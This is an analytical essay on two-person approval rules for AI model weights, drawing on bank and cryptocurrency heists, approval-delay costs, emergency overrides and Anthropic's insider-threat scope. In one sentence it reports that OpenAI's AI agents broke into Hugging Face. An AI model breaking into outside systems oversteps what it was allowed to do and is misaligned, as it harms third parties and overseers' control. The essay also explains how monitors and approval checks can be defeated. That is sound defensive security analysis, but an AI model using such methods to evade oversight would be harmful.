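The gang that robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast apparently needed no willing insider. On the night of 19 December 2004, it took control of the homes of two bank officials who had keys to the vault. It held one man's family, kidnapped the other's wife and told both men to go to work the next day. They stayed until their colleagues left at six, then let the robbers in. Over the next two hours the gang removed £26.5 million.

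Coercion removes most of the risk that a colleague will report the plot. A gang that holds someone's family can expect him to agree and stay silent, so it mainly needs another team of kidnappers for each extra approver.

Both gangs had to know who the key holders were and reach them at the same time. An organisation can make this harder by choosing the approvers at random each day or placing them in different cities. It can also give each approver a duress code, a second PIN that appears to grant the request but alerts the security team and holds back the file. An approver who fears for his children may not dare to use it.

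A lock that nobody can open outside fixed hours may protect the key holders better, because threatening them at night cannot get it open. But the Northern Bank gang kept two employees under threat overnight and through a full working day, so a delay of a few hours would not have stopped it.

### Five of nine keys within one company's reach

Ronin is a blockchain, a transaction record that several computers maintain jointly. The game company Sky Mavis ran it for its players, who used a "bridge" to move money between Ronin and a larger blockchain, Ethereum. The bridge paid out only if at least five of nine computers, called validators, signed the withdrawal.

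On 23 March 2022 thieves took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The total was worth more than $500 million. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, explains how they collected the five signatures. Sky Mavis staff were facing constant targeted phishing, and the thieves compromised one employee and used that access to enter the company's systems. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so the thieves now had four signatures.

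The fifth came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation linked to the company's game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions, and Axie DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the thieves used it three months later.

Although the bridge required signatures from five keys, two organisations could have supplied them, because Sky Mavis needed only one other validator to reach five. The old permission reduced the number of organisations to one. A Sky Mavis employee with the access that the hackers gained could presumably have robbed the bridge alone.

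The validators were machines, and the bridge did not require a person to approve even very large withdrawals. Sky Mavis also had no proper system for tracking large outflows. It discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Sky Mavis's first notice, Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), says the company had set the threshold at five because some validators had fallen behind the rest of the network. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight of nine, which would have left the thieves' five signatures three short. But any two validators that stopped working could now block every withdrawal, the kind of problem that had led the company to choose a lower threshold. Sky Mavis also began adding validators, with a target of 21 within three months and a long-term goal of more than 100.

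Who controls the validators matters more than how many there are, though an update to the notice blamed the theft on their small number. If Sky Mavis had run 40 of 90 validators and had standing permission to sign for five more, a 45-of-90 rule would have failed in the same way.

An AI laboratory could repeat this mistake without noticing. Suppose it gives signing keys to five senior people in different departments, who all keep them on company laptops. An administrator who can install software on every laptop may be able to use all five keys. Hardware keys that need a physical touch would make that harder. The laboratory should also set an expiry date on any permission to sign for someone else, so that the permission lapses even if everyone forgets it.

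### One web page for every signer

At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the approvers were different people with different keys. The exchange kept a large store of ether in a wallet that required signatures from three of six people, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). On 21 February 2025, three of them signed what looked like a routine transfer. The signatures instead gave thieves control of the wallet, and the thieves emptied it of $1.46 billion within 13 blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, or about three minutes.

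Bybit's signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the thieves altered the page through the computer of one of the supplier's developers. The page worked normally until a Bybit signer was about to approve a transfer from the targeted wallet. It then sent a different instruction to the signer's device. Once he had signed, the page restored the original details, so the next signer apparently saw an ordinary transfer too.

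The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that the attackers also kept to the developer's usual working hours, which helped them avoid notice. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that the security firm Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. Bybit could therefore have lost the money even if it had vetted its staff and secured its own computers perfectly.

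Nobody at Bybit knowingly took part. If one dishonest developer at the supplier could have changed the page alone, a single conspirator from outside Bybit would have been enough to defeat the rule. Requiring all six signatures would not have helped if all six signers relied on the same page.

Each signer approved the transaction on a separate hardware device, which gave them a second source of information. Fierman, an analyst cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, thinks they signed without verifying the full details on that device. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers did not check carefully, but put more weight on how hard checking would have been. The details were mostly unreadable code, and the most important difference was in the type of operation. Bybit had legitimately approved a similar operation before, so a fairly careful signer could have missed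 the difference.

Rivas and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to sign blindly. Bybit's wallet could run almost any instruction, although the exchange mostly needed it to send money. They suggest a simpler wallet that permits only ordinary transfers, which a device can display in plain words, and an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules, because people tire of reading code.

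The same attack would work on an approval system for model weights. The approver's screen might show a request to copy a small test model to a familiar cluster, while the server receives a request to send the best model to an outside address. Hashing the request would not help, because the hash only guarantees that the system runs what the approver signed, which may differ from what his screen showed. At least one approver should therefore read the request on a separate device that builds its display from the data he is about to sign. A different team should maintain that device's software.

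### Approving by habit

An accurate display is useful only to someone who reads it. Suppose an approver receives 20 requests a day, and an insider tries to steal the weights once in ten years. At 250 working days a year, the approver will see about 50,000 harmless requests for every malicious one, so he learns to expect harmless requests and is almost always right.

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps arriving without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. The approver also gets no feedback, because a harmless request turns out well whether or not he read it. In 2026 Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* described employees' review of commands from its coding agents as apparently weak, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless.

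An insider can exploit an approver's habit of approving familiar requests. She can file dozens of genuine requests that resemble the theft, then submit the fraudulent one on a Friday evening.

Adding another approver seems an obvious remedy, but people who share a task often leave it to each other, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose an approver working alone reads half of his requests carefully. If a second approver is just as careful and works independently, at least one of them reads

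1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75%

of the requests. If each relaxes because the other is there, and reads only 29%, the figure is about 50% and the second approver has added nothing. With three approvers, the break-even point is about 21% each.

People may not relax that much. Paired nurses in Westbrook's simulation showed a 10% drop. The same drop here, from 50% to 45%, would still leave the two approvers reading about 70% of requests between them. But the nurses faced errors that researchers had planted, whereas an approver may go years without seeing a bad request, so his attention could fall much further.

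### When extra people reduce security

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against simply adding people. He argued that adding guards at nuclear sites, which seemed an obvious answer to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less secure. Guards may neglect their duties because they expect others to act. A new guard may be an insider who can help attackers defeat the rest. Managers who feel safer may also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

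A treacherous guard is more dangerous than a treacherous approver. A guard is armed and stands close to the material, which gives him new ways to steal it, while an approver who can only grant or refuse requests cannot copy the weights by himself. If every request needs approval from all the approvers, adding one means a thief must win over or deceive one more person. But if any one member of a pool can approve a request, adding a member gives the thief one more person to choose from and may make the laboratory less secure.

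Overconfidence is probably the more serious problem for a laboratory. Suppose it lets 50 researchers copy the weights without a second person's approval, and each has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming willing to steal them in a given year as in the earlier examples. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%. The laboratory then introduces dual approval and, reassured, extends access to 200 people, any of whom may approve a request.

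If the rule works as stated, a theft needs two willing people and the chance of a theft is 1.75%, so the laboratory is safer despite the larger group. If the approvers grant every request without reading it, one willing person is enough and the chance is 18.1%. The rule would then have made theft almost four times as likely, because the laboratory relied on a two-person minimum that the approvers did not enforce.

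### Estimating the effective floor

A laboratory can estimate the effective floor by asking what each person can control, instead of how many people the policy names. For each person *i*, it lists the approvals that *i* could produce, honestly or otherwise. The list, *Aᵢ*, includes her own approval and any that she could obtain by:

- using a device she administers
- changing what an approver sees on the screen
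- adding an approver or taking over an account
- telling a subordinate to sign

If the rule requires *m* approvals, the effective floor is the size of the smallest group *G* whose lists together contain at least *m* different ones:

effective floor = min |G| such that |⋃ Aᵢ| ≥ m, for *i* in G

Ronin required signatures from five validators (*m* = 5). If we count organisations instead of people, Sky Mavis could supply all five alone, using its own four validators and, through the old permission, Axie DAO's. Revoking the permission would have left Sky Mavis with four, so at least two organisations would have been needed. At Bybit, anyone who could change the web page could obtain every signer's approval.

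Suppose a laboratory releases its weights when three of five approvers sign. It might find the following:

| What to count | What the laboratory finds | Fewest people who can obtain three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Independent people | Five people hold one key each | 3 |
| Independent devices | One administrator can install software on all five laptops and use the keys | 1 |
| Independent displays | All five read requests on one web page, which two engineers can change together | 2 |
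| Independent administrators | Two administrators together can replace the approvers | 2 |
| Independent reporting lines | One approver is a director, and two others report to her and would sign if she told them to | 1 |

The stated floor is three conspirators, but the smallest number in the last column is one. The laboratory gains nothing by securing the web page first, because the laptop administrator and the director can each still act alone. If it required two administrators to install software on the laptops and replaced the director with an approver from another department, the effective floor would be two. To reach three, it would also have to secure the web page and the list of approvers.

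Counting conspirators does not capture an approver's inattention, which varies from one request to the next. A laboratory can measure inattention by planting requests that the approver should refuse, with a safeguard that prevents the system from carrying them out. If the approver grants eight out of ten, a lone insider has roughly an 80% chance of getting a similar request approved. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Planted requests also counteract habituation, because the approver sees bad requests every month instead of once in a career.

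This count is an upper limit, since any route the laboratory has overlooked can only lower it. Someone who checked Ronin in January 2022 by asking who ran each validator would have wrongly concluded that a theft needed two organisations. The laboratory therefore has to repeat the count whenever it grants a temporary permission or changes a supplier. The count is also a poor measure of resistance to coercion, because it covers how many people an attacker must control and not how hard they are to threaten.

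### Separate channels and fewer requests

Requiring a second approval still gives some protection despite these failures. Bybit's three-signature rule protected the exchange against a lone dishonest signer, though not against a corrupted web page. On the day before the theft, none of the six signers could have emptied the wallet with only his own key. These cases also cannot show how often such rules fail, because a thief who gives up when she learns that she needs an accomplice leaves no theft to investigate.

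Giving approvers separate sources of information can protect against deception better than adding more approvers. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any one display without being noticed. If three approvers share a display, the attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving all of them. If two approvers use displays that fail independently, the chance of deceiving both is 1%. The true advantage would be smaller because real systems are never fully independent; two devices may run the same operating system, for example.

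The evidence on inattention also favours sending approvers fewer requests, in plainer language. If 19 of the 20 daily requests are routine copies to clusters the laboratory already uses, a program can check them against a list of permitted destinations. The approver then sees one request a day, or 2,500 in ten years instead of 50,000, and has time to ask why the researcher needs the copy. Changes to the list must also require two people.

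## What the second approval costs in delay and researcher time

Sending approvers fewer requests also saves time, mostly for the researchers who make the requests. Each request takes a few minutes of the approver's time, and the researcher loses any part of the wait that she cannot fill with other work. Some work never happens because researchers who expect a long wait do not bother to ask.

### Adding up the cost

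Suppose that researchers make *R* requests a week, and that each request needs *k* approvals taking *a* minutes each. The researcher waits *W* minutes and loses a fraction *f* of that time. The weekly cost is

cost = R × (k × a + f × W) + U

where U is the value, in working time, of the tasks that nobody attempted.

In a hypothetical laboratory, 200 researchers make 400 requests a week. Each request needs one approval, which takes the approver five minutes. The researcher waits 45 minutes for it and loses half of that time. Together they lose 27.5 minutes per request (5 + 22.5), or about 183 hours a week. The researchers work 8,000 hours a week in total, so the rule takes 2.3% of staff time, or a little over one working week per researcher each year.

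Waiting accounts for 150 of the 183 hours. Halving the wait would save 75 hours, while halving the time approvers spend reading would save only 17 and would probably make them miss more. The total depends heavily on *f*, the share of the wait that researchers lose, which a laboratory is unlikely to know. If researchers have other work to do and lose only a tenth of the wait, the total falls to 63 hours, but it rises to 333 if they lose all of it.

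The formula leaves out the cost of idle machines. For example, if a researcher has reserved 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 45-minute wait wastes $1,500 of computing, which is probably more than her lost time is worth.

U is the hardest part to measure, because requests that nobody makes aren't logged. A researcher who drops a task to avoid losing 22.5 minutes presumably thinks the task is worth less than that, so if the rule discourages 40 requests a week, the loss is at most 15 hours a week. This limit fails if the researcher overestimates the wait, or if the task is worth more to the laboratory than to the researcher, as an exploratory experiment with a small chance of a large result could easily be. Comparing the number of copies researchers made before and after the rule would at least show how many requests had disappeared.

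### Waiting for several approvers

Suppose that five people can approve a request, that each takes an hour to answer on average, and that they answer independently. Suppose also that anyone who has not yet answered is as likely to do so in the next minute as in any other. Five people then produce answers at a rate of five an hour, so the first arrives after 12 minutes on average. Four people remain, and the next answer takes another 60/4 = 15 minutes. The third takes 60/3 = 20 minutes more. If each person averages *T*, the expected wait for *k* approvals from *n* people is

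W = T × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

With five people, one approval takes 12 minutes on average, two take 27 and three take 47. Some waits are much longer. When three approvals are needed, about a quarter of requests take more than an hour.

People who are asleep or on holiday do not answer at all. If each person is reachable with probability *v*, independently of the others, we can calculate the chance of reaching enough approvers by replacing *p* with *v* in the earlier formula for the chance of finding enough willing insiders. The table uses *v* = 80%.

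| Approvals needed | Average wait if everyone is reachable | Chance that enough people are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 12 minutes | 99.97% |
| 2 of 5 | 27 minutes | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 47 minutes | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 137 minutes | 33% |
| 2 of 2 | 90 minutes | 64% |
| 3 of 3 | 110 minutes | 51% |

Adding two spare key holders to a 3-of-3 scheme, which makes it 3-of-5, cuts the wait for approval by more than half. A thief still needs three key holders, but now has ten possible trios to recruit instead of one.

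The availability figures are too optimistic when people are away at the same time. If only 40% of holders are reachable in the last week of December, the chance of assembling three of the five falls to 32%. The pandemic caused a similar problem for the root-key ceremonies in 2020 by stopping officers in many countries from travelling at the same time.

The waiting times may also be underestimates, because people who receive a request as a group tend to leave it to each other. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied this bystander effect at Meta, along with delay and reviewers' workload, in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*. Naming one person makes it clear who has to answer. But if that person still takes an hour, the researcher waits 60 minutes instead of the 12 she would wait if any of the five could answer. In the invented laboratory, those extra 48 minutes would add 160 hours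 of waiting a week.

Letting anyone answer weakens security, though, because an accomplice who knows that a request is coming can approve it before anyone else opens it. This defeats the purpose of assigning approvers at random. A laboratory that wants both random assignment and short waits needs approvers who answer quickly.

### How long code reviewers take

Code review provides the best public measurements of how long people wait for a colleague's approval. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) covers about nine million changes that Google's programmers made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median time for the whole review was under four hours. Small changes typically got a first response within an hour, and very large ones in about five hours. Earlier research found medians of roughly 15 to 20 hours at AMD, Microsoft and Google's Chrome OS project.

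Sadowski and colleagues think Google's reviews were fast partly because most changes needed only one reviewer. The changes were also small, with a median of 24 lines. Many teams used a system that rotated reviews among members, allowing for workload and holidays.

Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code, or 8% of a 40-hour week. That is more than three times the total for the invented laboratory, but not all of it should be attributed to security, because Google introduced code review mainly to make code easier to understand, and reviewers also use it to teach newcomers. All 44 people who answered a survey considered review valuable, although only two said the comments on their latest change had found a bug.

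At Meta, the median code change in early 2021 waited only a few hours for reviewers, but for the slowest quarter the wait could reach a day (Meta, 2022). Engineers' satisfaction depended on those slow reviews, so the company set out to shorten them. Automated reminders to the most likely reviewers cut the average wait by 7% and the share of changes waiting more than three days by 12%. Meta also tracked how long reviewers looked at each change, in case pressure to answer quickly led them to approve code unread. A laboratory that sets a target for approval times should also track how long its reviewers look at each request.

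Part of the delay comes after the reviewer approves. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) identifies two waits, one before the first response and another between acceptance and merging. Merging a change automatically on acceptance could remove the second. A storage system could likewise start copying the weights as soon as the approver agrees. Otherwise, a researcher who is at lunch when the approval arrives may return after her one-hour permission has expired.

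### More code than people can review

These measurements predate the recent growth in AI-written code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The average human-submitted change roughly doubled in length. Reviewers reached a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

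If requests for model weights also rose by 51%, the hypothetical laboratory would have 604 a week. Approving them would take 277 hours, or 3.5% of staff time, even if the extra requests did not lengthen the queue.

In 2022 Meta said that a colleague had to review every change "without exception". It now lets software approve some low-risk changes with no human reviewer. The software first excludes certain kinds of code, including code subject to US financial-reporting law. A statistical model then estimates the risk of each remaining change, and a language model reads it. By the time of the paper, the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put 331,000 into use.

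The median change closed much faster than under human review. Adams and colleagues give the reduction as "over 330%", which is impossible if taken literally. Engineering Enablement's *What are code reviews even for* interprets it as 3.3 times as fast, or about 70% less time. Changes that went through the system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that difference may be because the system selected safer changes, and the comparison was not a randomised trial.

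Incident rates are also a poor measure of insider risk. An engineer whose change qualifies for automatic approval has to deceive the software but not recruit a colleague, so the collusion floor for that change is one. This may be a sensible trade-off for routine edits, but it would be a poor one for code that can read model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a more limited use of AI, in which Claude helps to review routine changes and minor updates to code that a reviewer has already approved. Anthropic said that its code-review measures did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but gave no figures.

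### What AI developers say about security and speed

AI developers have said more about the cost of security in general than about the cost of approvals. In August 2026 OpenAI described a broad tightening of security after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and after early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

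OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model use it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns.

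Most of this burden came from isolating and monitoring AI systems, so it is not an estimate of what a two-person rule would require, but 2.3% of staff time looks modest beside it. A laboratory willing to stop part of its training for two weeks can probably spare the time for a colleague to check who copies the trained model.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a different restriction. OpenAI had begun to limit information about sensitive projects to the people working on them, which reportedly slowed development and made it harder for teams to collaborate. The article quotes one person as telling the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." The same person said the company later gave more people access to the particular things they needed. The remark is anonymous and includes no measurements, but it suggests that such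 restrictions can keep researchers from attempting work, because they cannot request a model or result they don't know exists.

Anthropic has started to measure how much strict security reduces researchers' productivity. The 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security practices, such as cutting them off from outside networks. Most of the effort went into running workloads there to test "what productivity cost they'll incur". The public update gives no results. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

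### Why delay leads people to use the emergency override

An approval system needs an emergency override for when approvers are unreachable or the system itself fails. A faulty update could make it reject every request, including the one to install a fix. Google's engineers call the override "breakglass", after fire alarms behind glass panels.

Delay gives honest people a reason to use the override when there is no emergency. In the invented laboratory, a researcher loses 22.5 minutes on an ordinary request. If the override takes two minutes and nobody questions it afterwards, she saves about 20 minutes each time she uses it. If the ordinary wait doubles, so does the time she loses by following the rule.

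Many hospitals keep drugs in computerised cabinets that normally release a dose only after a pharmacist has checked the order, with an override for urgent cases. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 publications on these cabinets in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, one of which warned that frequent overrides outside emergencies compromise patient safety and contribute to medication errors.

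Many hospitals also let staff authorise themselves to open a patient's record in an emergency. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which around 45% of the system's users had authorised themselves this way, opening about half of 100,000 patient records.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found that access outside the normal permissions was "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Nobody could feasibly check the log for misuse because it was so large and so many of the reasons recorded in it were uninformative. The few informative reasons did show which needs the normal permissions should have covered.

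If a laboratory's researchers used the override for 5% of 400 weekly requests, a reviewer would face more than 1,000 cases a year and could easily miss a theft among them. If they used it twice a year, the reviewer could investigate both cases thoroughly.

Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the override regularly, monitoring every use and restricting it to the team that keeps the service running. For one type of override, they would also require people to go to a specific room with extra physical security. Google usually has the user's own team review each case, since colleagues can recognise a strange action that an outsider would accept. Frequent overrides for the same task suggest that the normal system needs a safer way to do it.

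The override also becomes riskier as more people hold it. At the one-in-a-thousand yearly rate used earlier, the chance that at least one holder turns against the laboratory in a given year is 0.6% with six holders and 18% if all 200 researchers hold it.

The review after an override should also take more of the user's time than an ordinary request. If she has to spend an hour explaining what she did, she will use the override only when waiting for approval would lose her more than an hour. This discourages impatient use, but it does not deter a thief, who will have sold the weights before the review.

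An override that one person can use should not allow copying weights. It can let an engineer shut down a server or cancel someone's access, the actions most likely to be urgent during a theft. If an emergency might require broader access, a second person can grant it for a short time.

### Cutting the cost without lowering the collusion floor

One approval can cover several related copies. If a researcher needs to copy the same model to the same cluster four times in a day, the approver can allow all four at once with an approval that expires that evening. It must still name the model and the destination, as an approval for a single copy would. Anthropic's two-party control for model weights also grants temporary access that ends automatically.

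A laboratory can also put approvers on call, so that answering requests is their main job for the day. In the invented laboratory, 400 requests over a 40-hour week come to ten an hour, which would occupy one approver for 50 minutes of every hour. If requests arrived at random, each would take about 17 minutes on average, including time in the queue, or about six minutes with two approvers on call.

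Even if the approvers did no other work all week, the total staff time used would be roughly 100 hours with either one or two of them, because the second saves the researchers about as much time as he spends. Two approvers are better because one working alone would read requests almost without a break and would be likely to start approving them by habit.

However, an insider could wait for an accomplice's shift. To make this harder, the laboratory can draw two approvers at random each morning and assign each request at random to one of them. She could still wait for a day when her accomplice is drawn, but the wait would be longer and the outcome less certain.

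Laboratories save the most time on tasks that need no new approval. For example, two people can approve a small program that copies weights only between listed clusters, and researchers can then run it freely. Meta treats some automated code changes similarly. If a program always makes the same kind of edit by fixed rules, engineers review the program once instead of reviewing every change. If a language model writes the edits, each one needs its own check because the output may vary. A laboratory should likewise pre-approve only tasks whose effects it can specify in advance.

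| Arrangement in the invented laboratory | Requests a week | Average wait | Weekly cost | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval for every copy | 400 | 45 minutes | 183 hours | 2.3% |
| One approval covers four copies | 100 | 45 minutes | 46 hours | 0.6% |
| Two approvers on call | 400 | 6 minutes | 100 hours | 1.2% |
| Pre-approved tasks cover 95% of copies | 20 | 45 minutes | 9 hours | 0.1% |

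These savings cannot simply be added together. With only 20 requests a week, for instance, two full-time approvers would cost far more than the waiting they prevented. The table also leaves out the engineering time to build and maintain the programs, which could be considerable in the first year.

Many researchers do not need a copy of the weights. Someone who wants to test how a model answers questions can send them to a service that holds the weights and returns only the answers. She doesn't need approval for each test, and she may prefer this to managing an enormous file. The service can offer other narrow functions, such as training a modified version that stays in the same secure storage.

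Research on a model's internal workings is harder to accommodate, because it requires access to the numbers inside the model. A function that returned any number on request would let a patient insider collect the weights piece by piece. Instead, the laboratory could run the researcher's program where the weights are stored, without network access, and limit how much data she takes out each day. At 10 megabytes a day, one person would need more than 270 years to remove a terabyte. Researchers who needed more could request it through the ordinary two-person process. Raising the limit would also take two people.

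## What AI developers require and which insiders their rules leave out

Anthropic has probably published more than any other AI developer about its two-person rule for model weights. It has also said that its security standard does not aim to stop theft by the employees with the most access.

### From proposal to working system

In July 2023 Anthropic argued that two-party control was necessary to secure advanced AI. It wanted the control on every system that companies use to develop, train, host or deploy their most capable models. Nobody would have standing access to critical systems. Employees would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic said that large technology companies already worked this way and that even young laboratories could do it. It suggested that governments make the practice a condition of buying from AI companies and cloud providers,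 which could take effect sooner than a regulation.

By May 2025 Anthropic had a narrower version in use, which it described as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of protections it activated when it released its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, provide a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This is mandatory dual approval, with a stated minimum of two parties.

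Anthropic gave two reasons for the system. An attacker who took over one account would be less likely to reach the weights, and the security team would have less activity to monitor. Both reasons apply at least as well to a hacker with a stolen login as to a dishonest employee.

The two-party system was one of more than 100 new controls. Another limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, which could slow down even two insiders colluding to steal them. Anthropic called this limit preliminary and hoped to tighten it until a theft would take long enough for someone to notice. It also said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but did not say whether two-party control had any. If an exception let an engineer reach the weights alone, the number of insiders needed to steal them would fall from two to one.

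In February 2026 Anthropic listed the rule again, in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. A second employee had to approve requests for the weights and for unnamed "other sensitive resources". Anthropic redacted a footnote to this entry for public safety. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the rule was still on the list in August 2026, when Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten listed security controls without saying which six.

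### Insiders who are out of scope

The ASL-3 standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers that Anthropic aims to stop. A footnote separates "basic" insiders, who have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but placed sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope.

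"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not skill. A new researcher who barely understands the storage system is a sophisticated insider if she can ask to use it, while an expert hacker in the accounts department is a basic one.

This exclusion applies to the people whom two-party control governs, since anyone who can request temporary access to the weights is by definition a sophisticated insider. If 200 of a laboratory's 2,000 employees could make such requests, a standard with this scope would cover only the other 1,800. The software would still not act for any of the 200 alone, so the rule would offer some protection against them. But the laboratory would not be promising to withstand a researcher who looked for gaps in the system or recruited her approver.

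Anthropic included coercion among the attack methods it considered, and organised crime is in scope. But a researcher threatened by a gang may still be out of scope because of her access.

Anthropic's rules still leave out sophisticated insiders. In its August 2026 report, the company said that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could yet stop these insiders or the most capable state hackers, according to ai.rud.is. It expects the task to get harder because it is adding computing from providers whose security varies and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Model weights also become more tempting to steal as Anthropic closes the easier ways of using its models without safeguards.

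### The dispute over the definition

Anthropic added the exclusion to its safety policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections. Critics outside the company objected to both the change and its timing. They read the earlier text as a promise to withstand theft by employees in general, and suspected that Anthropic had weakened the standard because the company could not meet it. They acknowledged other explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep.

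Anthropic justified the change by arguing that theft of the weights contributed little to the main risk ASL-3 was meant to address, which was that amateurs might use a model to help make chemical or biological weapons. The critics replied that thieves would want a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread to anyone. They also pointed out that the ASL-3 standard would have to last until models became capable enough to require the next one.

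The critics' most practical objection concerned hackers, who often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic could not stop an employee with access to the weights, the critics doubted that it could stop a criminal gang using her login. The objection has some merit, but a gang that has only her password lacks her security key and cannot walk over to a colleague's desk to explain why a request is urgent. Two-party control could therefore work fairly well against the gang even if it works badly against her. This difference disappears if the gang controls her laptop and waits for her to make a genuine request, because it can then use the access that her colleague approves.

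Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people the exclusion covers. The company did not define "systems that process model weights", and the critics thought the phrase might include a large share of its technical staff. They also noted that employees often judge their company's security by considering how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard does not aim to stop those employees, they cannot use that test to tell whether the company meets the standard.

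Later in 2025 the argument turned to cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from their own data centres, and Anthropic lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers in scope. A critic argued that such a team, with an executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights, which would mean Anthropic was breaking its own policy.

A senior member of Anthropic's security staff replied that the ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Another employee said the scenario was out of scope because people at a cloud provider could count as insiders. The critic estimated that on this reading the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee then clarified that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and said he did not know why the policy used broader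 wording. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against cloud staff who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights, though he said the judgement was not his to make.

Others defended the cloud companies. Amazon designs its servers so that no operator can read a customer's data, and an outside security firm that reviewed the design found no gap. The critic answered that the design helps against someone who logs in, but less against someone with unlimited time to work on the hardware. Neither side could point to a public test on machines that run Claude.

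Anthropic's two-person rule would not protect the weights if one engineer at a cloud provider could extract them alone, however carefully Anthropic's employees approved each other's requests. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval of access, but the public cannot see how well the partners comply.

### Binding the chief executive

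Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends, but does not require, a much more ambitious standard. It applies once AI can do the work of a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or once automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Under this standard, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the AI to contribute much to a catastrophe. That will probably require restrictions on all employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO".

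The recommendation would thus bring sophisticated insiders back into scope, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to it unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to follow the recommendations in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the previous policy presented some of the industry recommendations as unilateral commitments.

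The recommendation concerns an internal usage policy, meaning rules about what staff may do with the company's models. It does not specifically call for a two-person rule, and it allows a developer to enforce the policy through "controls and/or monitoring". A developer could therefore rely heavily on monitoring, which may detect a theft of weights only after it has happened.

Anthropic's plan for this stage also relies on detection. It intends to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. In August 2026 it was far from that goal. According to ai.rud.is, one of its monitors sampled only 0.2% of one broad category of internal traffic, so it had about a one-in-500 chance of catching a single harmful exchange there.

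A two-person rule is also harder to enforce on a chief executive than on an engineer, because he can pressure any approver who works for him. The second person would have to be somebody he cannot dismiss, such as a board member. Anthropic already applies this principle to changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting a separate trust that helps govern the company. Anthropic has not said publicly whether anyone outside the chief executive's authority must approve changes to the system that guards the weights.

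### RAND's levels and other developers

Anthropic recommends protecting against theft at this stage with security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". SL4 is the fourth of five security levels for model weights that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 their highest-priority operations.

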